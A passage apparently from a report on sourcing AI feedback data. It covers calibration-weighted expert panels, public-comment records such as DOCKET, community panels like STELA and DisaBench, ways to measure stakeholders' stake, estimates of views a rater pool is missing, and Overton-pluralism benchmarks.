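The organizers use the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to convert this into a p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. That p-value, about 0.00014 here, is the expert's calibration score. Half the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them, so she was far too sure of herself.

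| True values in the four intervals | Test statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.00014 |

The third row shows an expert whose ranges were too wide. She loses marks for this, but far fewer than the overconfident expert in the last row.

An expert can be well calibrated and still too vague to be useful, so the method also scores informativeness, or how concentrated her estimates are. Suppose the possible values run from 0 to 100, with no value favoured in advance, and her middle estimate is 50. A range from 30 to 70 then scores 0.55, and a range half as wide, from 40 to 60, scores 1.15.

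The expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her average informativeness, or zero if her calibration falls below a cutoff. An expert with the calibration in the second row (0.62) and an informativeness of 0.55 gets a weight of 0.62 × 0.55, or 0.34. The overconfident expert has a higher informativeness, 1.15, but gets a weight of only 0.00016, about 2,000 times smaller. The formula is designed so that, over many questions, experts get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Organizers normally choose the cutoff that gives the combined panel its best score on the test questions, which often leaves some good experts with no weight.

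Many specialists do badly on calibration. Across 49 studies, only 140 of 530 experts scored at least 0.05, the usual threshold in statistical tests, though most studies had at least one or two who did. The best and worst scores in a study typically differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. Calibration measures how well people judge their own uncertainty, which is only part of expertise. A pharmacist could recognize every dangerous dose and still give ranges that are too narrow when asked how many patients those doses would harm.

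### Whether weighting beats a simple average

Testing experts takes time, so it should produce better answers than weighting everyone equally. Whether it does depends partly on what organizers average. A simple method is to average the experts' quantiles, but if one expert's range is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, this gives 45 to 55, which neither believes. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps both ranges, with half the weight on each.

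*Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2016) compared performance weights with averaging experts' quantiles and averaging their distributions in 33 studies. Averaging quantiles gave the best combined score in only four studies, and its calibration score was below 0.05 in 18. Averaging distributions is a stronger alternative to performance weights. In the later set of 49 studies, its calibration score fell below 0.05 about as often as that of performance weights, though performance weights tended to score higher and give narrower ranges.

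Both comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weights. Luck can have a large effect when there are few questions. With ten questions, an expert has a calibration score of 0.83 if 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in her four intervals. If one true value moves from the third interval to the fourth, her score drops to 0.31. Weights based on such scores may reward people who happened to do well on those questions.

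Cross-validation is a fairer test because researchers set the weights using some of the test questions and score the combined answer on the others. Earlier cross-validation studies gave conflicting results. In 2017 Colson and Cooke published what Hanea and colleagues describe as the largest analysis. With 80% of the questions used to set the weights, performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Equal weights were better calibrated on the questions held back, but performance weights scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false confidence could reasonably prefer equal weights. Cooke invented this method of performance weighting, so a large independent test would be valuable.

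Hanea and colleagues report that weighting experts by performance usually gives better calibrated and more informative results than weighting them equally, but that equal weights often do quite well. Even cross-validation uses only test questions, because the answers to the questions that prompted a study are rarely known in time. Test questions are worth including whichever weights the organizers use, because without them nobody can measure which weighting did better.

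### Status, experience and accuracy

Most organizers choose experts by reputation, so in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether reputation predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people from fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants introduced themselves and rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and the others would do. They then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed them, and answered again.

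People largely agreed about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even though some groups consisted mostly of strangers who had heard introductions of about a minute. But these ratings were not statistically significantly correlated with accuracy in any of the six workshops.

Reputation could still be weakly related to accuracy, because the study's groups were small. In a group of 20, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be significant, and one group of that size reached 0.441. After discussion, people with higher ratings were more accurate in five of the six workshops, though in one of these the correlation was almost zero. The average of the six correlations, with more weight on the larger groups, is about 0.18 in favour of reputation, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.36. A correlation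 of 0.18 would explain about 3% of the differences in accuracy, which is too little to pick out the best person in a room.

Discussion was more useful. It improved average accuracy in every workshop, and in all but one, the group's average after discussion was about as good as the highest-rated person's first answers, or better.

Everyone in these workshops had been chosen for relevant experience or training, so the study provides little evidence about choosing experts over the general public. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) made that comparison. Experts had smaller errors on all four questions. The effect of being an expert was between 2 and 16 times as large as the effect of gender, and age made a significant difference on only one question. This supports choosing people by expertise rather than demographics for factual forecasts like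 these. But expertise, age and gender together explained only about 1% to 5% of the differences in error, so many laypeople must have done better than many experts.

Narrow specialization may even be a disadvantage. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), researchers were no better at predicting replications in their own area than outside it, and may have been slightly worse. They were more optimistic about their own area, where 63% of their forecasts gave the original result at least a 75% chance of replicating, compared with 51% of their forecasts elsewhere. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) found no link between accuracy and education, publications or experience, but numeracy and self-reported knowledge of statistics correlated moderately with accuracy.

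A developer could therefore use credentials to find people who know the subject, then use a test to choose among them.

### Using these methods for AI feedback

The test is the easiest part to borrow. A developer can mix comparisons with known correct answers into a rater's ordinary work and give more weight to raters who choose correctly. OpenAI's early screening selected for agreement with its researchers, whereas this method rewards a pharmacist who is right when the researchers are wrong. Raters could also say how sure they are. If someone is right only 60% of the time when she says she is 90% sure, the developer should trust her confident answers less.

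A test for choosing raters has to resemble the work they will do. Hanea and colleagues see no reason to assume that someone who does well on one kind of task will do well on another. For example, a rater who can name the ingredients of a hundred drugs may still miss advice that is dangerous only for people with kidney disease.

Expert panels are too slow to supply most preference data. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that about 20 questions a day is reasonable. If all ten members of a panel judged every comparison at that rate, MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons would take more than 500 working days. Choosing between two answers is quicker than estimating three quantiles, but even at ten times the speed, Community Alignment's 233,000 comparisons would take over 1,100 days. Panels are better suited to writing grading criteria, preparing test questions, and settling disputes in which a wrong answer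 could seriously hurt someone. Larger groups of raters can then apply the criteria.

SSHAC studies come in four levels, so a developer need not use the most elaborate one for everything. The simplest has a small team and at least two reviewers, while the third has five or more evaluators and three workshops. A company might use the simplest level for advice on mild hay fever and the third for advice on blood thinners.

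None of these methods can test a value judgment, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. A panel can estimate how many patients would bleed after doubling a dose, but whether that number justifies a warning that frightens everyone else is a value judgment. Experts often answer both questions at once, since a doctor who calls a reply "unsafe" has already decided how much risk is acceptable. The developer should ask the doctor how many people are likely to be harmed, and ask patients and the public how much risk they would accept.

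Even this doesn't completely separate facts from values. Missing a tablet also raises the risk of a clot, so a panel asked only about bleeding will make caution look better than it is. Whoever writes the questions decides which harms count, so patients and carers should see the questions before the experts do and point out any harm the organizers have left out.

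## Public comments and community panels as samples of people with a stake

Patients and carers can point out a harm that experts have missed only if somebody asks them or they come forward on their own. US federal agencies have relied on people coming forward since 1946, through a process called notice and comment. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to comment, and must answer the significant comments when it issues the final version. People have little reason to write unless a rule affects them or something they care about, so the process has produced a large record of feedback from people selected by stake rather than demographic share.

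### What 42 million comments contain

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. Language models split the rules into provisions, each a single requirement, permission or ban, and split the comments into 13.6 million claims. One comment from the American Civil Liberties Union about a privacy rule became five claims. A search program then paired claims with provisions they might concern, and a language model judged the most likely pairs. The researchers linked comments to agencies' replies in the same way. One researcher checked a sample of the models' labels by hand, could decide on 102 of them, and agreed with 97, though seeing the model's answer first may have made agreement more likely.

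Spangher and colleagues have not yet run the full matching on the 30.6 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Most of their findings come from about 8 million readable comments to other agencies.

Different kinds of commenter raised very different concerns.

| Who commented | Most common concern | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Costs and jobs, 63% | Scientific evidence, 15% |
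| Law firms | Legal authority, 67% | Costs and jobs, 13% |
| Labour unions | Safety, 39% | Costs and jobs, 30% |
| Expert organizations | Health, 29% | Costs and jobs, 25% |
| Advocacy groups | Environment, 44% | Health, 11% |
| Individuals | Environment, 35% | Health, 20% |

The difference is partly because the groups comment on different rules, but they also raise different concerns about the same rule. Safety was the main concern in 2% of industry's feedback and under 1% of law firms', so an agency that heard only from these two groups would learn little about accidents at work.

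A language model classed about 30% of the comments as coming from specialists because they made technical arguments, cited statutes or dealt with particular provisions. Nearly one in ten comments from individuals were classed this way. The 30% figure can't hold for the whole record, because individuals wrote about 7.7 million of the 8.3 million comments. Even if every organization wrote as a specialist, the overall share would be under 17%. The figure probably comes from a sample with a larger share of comments from organizations. The label also depends on how people write. The model could class a nurse who explains in plain words what happens on her ward at night as a generalist, even though she may know more than a lawyer who cites three statutes.

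To see whether comments changed the rules, Spangher and colleagues examined 1,000 pairs, each made up of a comment and a provision that the agency had changed or added. For changed provisions, the agency used wording from 10.8% of the comments in the final rule and addressed another 11.8% in its own words. For added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. In one case, a commenter objected to a restricted area for aircraft, saying it would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule limited its use to 36 days. The commenter may have taken that number from the plans for the area, so shared wording suggests influence but doesn't prove it. The sample also left out comments on provisions that stayed the same, so the share of all comments that changed a rule must be lower.

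Even so, an agency can adopt a good point that only one person made, which a reward model can't do.

### How closely language models match real commenters

Gathering comments takes months, so an agency or developer might use a language model to predict them instead. Spangher and colleagues tested this on 558 dockets, each containing a proposed rule, its comments and the final version. They used five models released in 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better. They gave each model the proposed provisions and had it predict the claims people would make.

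Only 18–30% of the models' claims made the same point as a real comment. Telling a model to write as a union, a company or another kind of commenter changed that share by at most about two percentage points. A claim that nobody else made can still be correct, and a person with rare knowledge would also score low on this test. But the models' claims also differed in kind from people's. About 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's. Under 1% drew on experience, compared with 6% of people's, and 5% opposed a proposal, compared with 30%. People commented on 46% of the provisions in a docket, concentrating on the ones that mattered to them, whereas the models' claims covered 78–99%.

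The table shows how often a model and a commenter agreed when they addressed the same point.

| Model | With government commenters | With industry | With labour unions | With all commenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 59% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 60% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 44% | 26% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 55% | 46% | 53% |

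Four of the five models agreed most with government commenters, and four agreed least with unions. GPT-5's figure for unions is too uncertain to distinguish from its figures for the other groups. The judging was also unreliable, since four other models confirmed only 18–33% of the verdicts that a claim and a comment were on opposite sides. Two other judges that assessed every claim-comment pair still found the lowest agreement with unions.

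This doesn't show that the models are biased against unions, because human commenters also agree with unions less than with other groups. For comparison, the researchers used claims that people had made about other rules from the same agency, which agreed with unions' claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23–36% of the time. In the main text, the researchers describe the models as even less favourable to unions than people are, but in the appendix they conclude that the models are no more opposed. The appendix is more convincing because it draws on this comparison, though the comparison included few union claims.

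### Correcting the measure of representation

Agreement doesn't show whether a model raises a group's points. Spangher and colleagues originally measured this by dividing a group's share of matched claims by its share of all comments. A score of 1 was supposed to mean that the model represented the group proportionally. They later found that unions would score 2 to 4 even if the matches within each docket were random.

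The error came from differences in docket size. A model writes about as many claims for a rule that drew a few comments as for one that drew thousands, so a real claim in a small docket is three to four times as likely to match one of the model's. Union claims tend to be in small dockets, especially those about aviation.

Suppose one docket has 40 claims, 20 of them from unions, and another has 160 claims, none from unions. The model matches ten claims in each by chance. About five of its 20 matches will be union claims, which is 25%, although unions made only 10% of the claims. Unions therefore score 2.5 on the original measure even though the model does not favour them.

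The corrected measure compares the number of matches with the number expected if the model had drawn them at random from each docket. In the example, the expected number for unions is five, half of the ten matches in the small docket and none in the large one, so unions score 1. Spangher and colleagues also adjusted for differences between agencies and grouped law firms with the clients they represented. Across ten runs, every group scored between 0.97 and 1.04, with unions at 1.03. Unions' points therefore appeared in the models' output about as often as other groups' points, even though the output took the opposite side more often. Random matching errors pull the scores towards 1, so biases of a few per cent could remain.

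A developer who compares its raters' views with a public record could make the same mistake, and should compare them topic by topic.

### Organized interests, mass campaigns and silence

Notice and comment reaches people who have heard about a proposal, have time to respond and think that responding will help. Organizations are much more likely to meet all these conditions. Industry sent about 164,000 of the comments and labour unions about 5,500. Spangher and colleagues see support for the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's theory that well-resourced groups dominate rulemaking by writing in the technical and legal terms that agencies must address. Industry's focus on costs and law firms' focus on legal authority fit this theory. To confirm it, researchers would also need to show that agencies adopt these groups' suggestions more often.

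Campaigns can distort the record even more. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received about 25 million comments, most of them produced by organized campaigns. At least some were automated or used other people's names.

To limit this effect, Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments and counted each group once. A fifth of the 10.8 million comments from the main federal website fell into 424 groups, each with at least 1,000 copies. The largest group contained about 98,000 copies of one text about national monuments. Counting that text once makes sense if the agency wants to know which arguments people have, but less so if it wants to know how many people care, since 98,000 people may have sincerely endorsed the letter. The method also misses campaigns that reword every copy, which language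 models now make easy.

A developer who let volunteers supply preference data would be more vulnerable to organized campaigns than an agency that takes public comments. A campaign could send in thousands of identical choices, and the reward model would be trained on all of them.

People who don't comment are harder to account for, because there are no comments from them to work with. Some lack the time or the English to comment. Others don't know that a decision affects them, which is likely to be common with AI. A tenant may never learn that a landlord used a chatbot to sort applications. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried using a language model to represent absent groups at a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Its contributions included points that participants had not considered, but some were too general. A developer could use a model this way to work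 out whom to invite, but should not use it in place of those people.

### Panels from affected communities

Recruiting a panel can bring in people who would never have commented. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States to find out what rules chatbots should follow. The participants were women or members of African American, Latino or Southeast Asian communities, groups the researchers chose partly for their history of marginalization and partly because they were feasible to recruit. The researchers did not select people by how much they used chatbots or what they stood to lose, so the panel represents stake only through group membership. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that belonging to a group is not the same as having a standpoint.

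Experts on hateful speech listed themes for each group, and a language model generated conversations on those themes. The researchers picked borderline conversations, leaving out any that were plainly harmless or very offensive. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's answers were, spent 90 minutes discussing their reasons, and rated the answers again. The researchers turned the participants' objections and suggestions into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

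In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that five years in industry made the engineer ineligible. One participant said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell and directed the user to someone who could. Another worried that such an answer might put someone off higher education altogether. A fact-checker could have caught the unsupported claim, but people who had faced similar barriers may have been quicker to see the harm the mistake would do.

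Bergman and colleagues sorted the rules by theme and compared them with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the share of each set that fell under each theme.

| Theme | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble (admits uncertainty, avoids assumptions) | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
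| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Respects rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The groups also produced some very specific rules. Latino participants wanted chatbots to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants didn't want chatbots to infer race from skin colour. The focus groups didn't mention privacy or the long-term dangers of AI, which some of the developers' rules covered. That probably reflects the sample conversations more than people's priorities, because participants mostly responded to what the researchers showed them. The study also had no group from the general population, so it can't show which rules depended on belonging to these communities.

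Later projects recruited people more directly by experience. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied a South Korean prejudice against people who attended universities outside Seoul. They asked applicants to describe how the stereotype had hurt or upset them, then chose 20 people to try to make chatbots express it. Participants used their experience of discrimination to test the models, and many felt empowered, but the work also caused stress and negative thoughts about their own group. An application question like this is an easy way to find people with a stake. The researchers turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, who may have been among those the stereotype had harmed most.

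In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) gave participants more power. They ran five workshops at Microsoft with over 100 disabled people, who described how AI systems had failed them. Disabled contributors then helped define 12 kinds of harm and could veto any they did not recognize as meaningful. The list includes several harms that general safety categories don't spell out for disability, such as pity, worse answers once a user mentions a disability, and advice that reinforces a mental health problem. In one case, a model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. In another, a user who felt unsafe leaving home asked what could go wrong and got a long list of dangers.

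Four people with experience of disability helped label 525 answers from three models. Two automatic filters caught only 1% and 2% of the answers that these annotators labelled harmful. But the two annotators assigned to each answer often disagreed. Their average kappa was 0.31, and it fell to 0.09 for pity. A fifth person, with red-teaming expertise but no experience of disability, settled the 143 disputes and found harm in 57 of them. Kim and colleagues believe this person missed subtle harms. They may be right, but the study had only one adjudicator, who saw only disputed answers, so it can't separate the effect of experience from that of personal strictness. The workshops also recruited through a disability employee network, so disabled people without jobs were probably missing.

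A project can also draw on both community members and specialists. The health chatbot project in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) used data collected in communities and the views of domain experts to decide what to test and how to judge the answers.

### A representative sample writes the rules

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked a cross-section of the public instead. They worked at Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, and recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They could not match on race because the survey company did not track it. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, after a trial without this screen produced poor data. This screen left out some people whom AI might affect without their knowledge.

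Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and could add rules of their own. They cast 38,252 votes. Software divided them into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers gave each rule a consensus score:

score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

A rule with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77, above the cutoff of about 0.72. A rule with 98% and 70% scores 0.69 and falls below it, so strong support in one group could not make up for weak support in the other.

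*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if it is large and united enough for the software to identify as a group. The formula also counts a pass as a lack of support. Suppose a rule was meant to help people who use screen readers. If 60% of each group agreed with it and the rest passed, it would score 0.36 and fail, although nobody opposed it.

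About half of the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on answers that are easy to understand, and included a rule about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did equally well at language and mathematics.

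A general sample also wanted impartiality, which suggests that the focus groups' most distinctive theme did not depend on recruiting marginalized communities. The community panels added detail. A representative public can agree that a chatbot should accommodate disabled people, but a developer wouldn't know from that rule alone to test whether the chatbot directs a blind cook's hand to a hot pan.

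### Ways to measure stake

All these projects used a rough sign that someone had a stake, such as writing a comment or belonging to a group. A developer could measure that stake more directly by asking how often a person encounters the system in a given use, how much a mistake could hurt them, whether they could undo the damage, and how easily they could avoid it.

| Measure | Question for a possible rater | A check on the answer |
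|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How often in the past year did you, or someone making a decision about you, use a chatbot for this? | Usage records, with consent |
| Severity | What would happen if the answer were wrong and you followed it? | An estimate from a specialist |
| Reversibility | Could you put it right, and what would that take? | Records of appeals, refunds or recovery times |
| Ability to avoid | Whom else could you ask, and could you refuse to use the system? | A list of the alternatives actually open to the person |

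Usage alone would be a misleading measure of how much someone has at stake. Suppose one person asks a chatbot for recipes 300 times a year, and a patient asks it about a blood thinner twice. The chatbot is wrong 1% of the time in both uses. If a bad recipe wastes a hundredth of a day and bad drug advice leads to ten days in hospital, the expected yearly loss is 0.03 days for the first person and 0.2 days for the patient, who has nearly seven times as much at stake. If the patient checks with a pharmacist half the time and always catches the mistake, her expected loss falls to 0.1 days, but it stays at 0.2 days if she has no pharmacist nearby.

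Severity needs more than one scale, because dangerous physical advice may break no law and denying someone the right to vote may cause no physical injury. Kim and colleagues at Microsoft separately rated how urgently someone would need to respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person. Some of their annotators gave higher scores overall than others, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. A developer should therefore ask people to rank possible harms instead of comparing one person's "severe" with another's "moderate". The seriousness of a prompt explained only about 1% of the variation in whether a model gave a harmful answer, so the developer has to measure the chance of a harmful answer separately.

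Reversibility should have its own threshold, because an average can hide permanent losses. A wrong answer about a scholarship may be easy to correct before the deadline but impossible afterward. The developer could reserve places for people who face permanent losses, even if those losses are rare.

A user who can switch a chatbot off can still be harmed by it. Kim and colleagues note that an overlong, badly organized answer strains a reader with dyslexia even if she expects it, so telling users to be careful doesn't protect her. Other people can't avoid a system because an employer, landlord or benefits office uses it on them. They may not appear in the system's usage records, so the developer would have to find them through the organizations that bought it.

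The developer can also invite chatbot users after relevant conversations, which reaches people who would never have volunteered. It should draw users at random, not conversations. Otherwise, someone with 300 conversations would be 150 times as likely to be invited as someone with two.

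## Finding justified views that a rater pool lacks

Inviting chatbot users at random brings new people into a rater pool, but it doesn't show the developer which views the pool still lacks. For that, the developer needs an audit that identifies which views are absent or outvoted, and which of those deserve a place. Many rare views are wrong, and a pool loses nothing without them. An audit is worthwhile because some rare views are justified, meaning they rest on evidence or reasons that hold up when informed people challenge them.

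For example, patients are usually told never to take two tablets to make up for a missed one. But the official instructions for rivaroxaban, a common blood thinner, allow patients on a starting dose of 15 mg twice a day to take two tablets at once if they have missed one. If one nurse in a pool knows this and everyone else votes for "never double up", the model will learn the wrong answer for those patients.

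### Asking raters for their reasons

Two raters can choose the same answer for different reasons, one because it warns about bleeding and the other because it is longer. An audit therefore has to collect reasons as well as choices. Some datasets, such as Community Alignment, already contain both.

A short explanation may not reveal what the rater knows or how she came to know it. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman et al., 2026) tests a fuller method called reflexive annotating. Thirty crowd workers first noted how their ethnicity, gender and ability had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two adverts, one for a secretarial job and one for a luxury skin product. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and explained the connection.

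One woman tagged her gender when she criticized the job advert and her ethnicity when she criticized the skincare advert. A fixed demographic profile would not have shown which trait mattered to each judgment. Another woman first called the job advert very fair, but on reflection noticed that asking for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people with perfect English, an objection that her rating alone would not have shown.

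The method is slow. Workers took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, so each text cost about £2.40 per person. Some found it painful to revisit discrimination, and others wrote almost nothing. One highlighted the word "exclusive" without saying whether she approved of it. The study also had no comparison group that gave reasons without the identity exercises, so it can't show how much the exercises added.

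For medical advice, a developer could replace most of the identity questions with one about knowledge: "What have you seen, done or studied that makes you think so?" The developer could ask it only about answers the raters disagree on, plus a random sample of the rest, since raters can also agree on a mistake.

Next, two people separately sort the reasons into distinct views. They need a rule for when two reasons count as the same view. One workable rule is to group two reasons together if the same change to the answer would satisfy both raters.

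A language model could sort thousands of reasons quickly, but it might lose the unusual ones. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examines a Canadian consultation on AI strategy. The government used language models, with human review, to process the responses. Mahajan compared 5,253 responses on two topics with the official six-sentence summary of each topic. Software scored each response by its similarity to the nearest sentence in the summary, and Mahajan counted a response as excluded if it scored more than one standard deviation below average.

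By this measure, the summaries excluded 17% of responses on one topic and 15% on the other. Those totals mean little, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies that far below its average. The differences between groups are more informative. On education, the summary excluded 79% of responses in a group that criticized educational technology and none in a group about skills for work. Similarity scores can also reflect tone, so an angry response may score low even if the summary includes its point. An auditor who uses a language model should therefore check the smallest and most critical groups of reasons by hand.

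### Estimating how many views remain unseen

Suppose the coders find 30 distinct views in 200 reasons. Twelve views appear once, six appear twice, and the other 12 more often. The rare views give a clue to how many the sample has missed, because if new views are still turning up, the sample probably doesn't include them all.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and his wartime colleague Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next reason will express a new view. If f₁ is the number of views seen once and n is the number of reasons, then

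unseen share ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

We can see why by removing one of the 200 reasons at random. The chance that its view appears nowhere among the other 199 is exactly 12 in 200.

Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area, estimates the total number of views. It also uses f₂, the number of views seen twice:

total views ≥ 30 + f₁² / (2f₂) = 30 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 42

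At least 12 views are therefore probably missing. If they share the unseen 6% equally, each accounts for one reason in 200. Collecting another 200 reasons would then reveal seven or eight of them, and collecting another 600 instead would reveal about 11. The true number of views could be much higher than 42, because a sample of this size contains almost no information about views held by one person in 10,000.

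Both estimates assume the reasons are independent. If 200 people sent the same form letter repeating a common view, n would double and the estimated unseen share would fall to 3%, although the developer would have learned nothing. The coders should count each view once per person and each form letter once, however many people send it.

The estimates also depend on how finely the coders divide the views. If a second coder decided that six of the 12 views seen once were versions of common ones, the sample would contain 24 views, the unseen share would be 3%, and Chao1 would give 27 instead of 42. Publishing both coders' estimates would show how much they depend on this judgment.

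### Views outside the recruitment frame

Neither formula can detect views that the recruitment method excludes. The estimates describe what the developer would find by recruiting more people in the same way. If the developer recruits online and in English, the estimated unseen share could fall to zero while the pool still included no one who speaks only Urdu.

To look further, the developer needs a record that people created for another purpose, such as calls to a medicines helpline, reports of medication errors, or public comments like those in DOCKET. The coders sort it by the same rule and list the views that the pool lacks. It is better to use several kinds of record because each has its own gaps. For example, a complaints file omits people who never complain.

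The list then shows whom to recruit. Automatic methods can help only with groups that already appear in the data. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) presents a method for estimating how different groups rate texts when a language model supplies most of the ratings. The method learns which groups' ratings the model predicts worst, then collects more human ratings from those groups. In a test on politeness, it collected about 12 ratings from people aged 50 or over, compared with nine under random sampling. The error in that group's estimated average fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points.

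Despite this gain, the average error across all three age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points because the error grew for other groups. A developer might accept that trade-off if older people have more at stake. But if nobody in the data is blind, the method can't show developers that they should recruit a blind person.

### Views that model answers leave out

Views missing from the rater pool can also be missing from the finished model's answers, so the developer should also test which views those answers omit. Researchers call an answer Overton-pluralistic if it covers every reasonable view on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that the public considers acceptable.

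In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 60 questions about values. They recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three questions in their own words and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Participants also rated how well each model's answer represented their view, on a scale of 1 to 5. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

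A model's score is the average share of viewpoints its answers cover. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints, so an answer that covered only two of them would score 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of participants who hold it. If the two covered viewpoints were those held by 61% and 5% of participants, the same answer would score about 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score. Their combined score was only 0.69, even though a viewpoint counted as covered if any one of them covered it. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a developer can't fill every gap by collecting answers from several models.

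Even a perfect score would reveal little about rare views. About 60 people answered each question, so a view held by 2% of the population had a 30% chance of being absent from the sample. If only one person held it, they would be unlikely to form a separate group. The paper counts a view as reasonable if it has suggestive evidence behind it, even if few people agree, but its method finds views only through the people who vote for them.

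A developer could adapt the test by replacing the voting groups with the audit's list of views, then asking people who hold each view whether the answer represents it. The developer should not yet replace these people with a language model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict participants' ratings on the 15 political questions and reported a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. But each of those comparisons replaced people's ratings for only one model. If all eight models are ranked by the predicted scores in the paper's table, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranks first on predicted scores but seventh on human ratings.

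*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes a test that breaks online discussions into claims and checks how many a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, so a developer should run such tests both with and without a stated user belief. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares model output with individual human responses without using preset categories, which may help it find details that broad viewpoints miss.

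Answers also have to cover the right views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that an answer can be diverse while including views that the relevant people don't hold. Only four of the 70 works in their survey met their criteria for studying Overton pluralism with a defined human population. All four used a whole population, and none tested whether answers covered the range of views within a country or a subgroup.

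### Answers that are more popular than expected

Once the developer has a list of absent and outvoted views, it has to decide which to act on. One method uses raters' guesses about one another's answers to find cases in which the majority is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

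Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, so "no" gets more votes than predicted, and the rule selects it.

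The same calculation can recover the pharmacists' answer in the missed tablet example, in which 63% of raters preferred the dangerous answer A. Suppose raters who chose A predict that 85% of all raters will choose it, and raters who chose B predict that 70% will choose A. The average prediction for A is then 79%. A's actual share is 16 points lower, so the calculation selects B, even though only 37% of raters chose it.

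In tests on 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. It also helped with the prices of artworks. The average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 piece above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time, because they all knew most art is cheap. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

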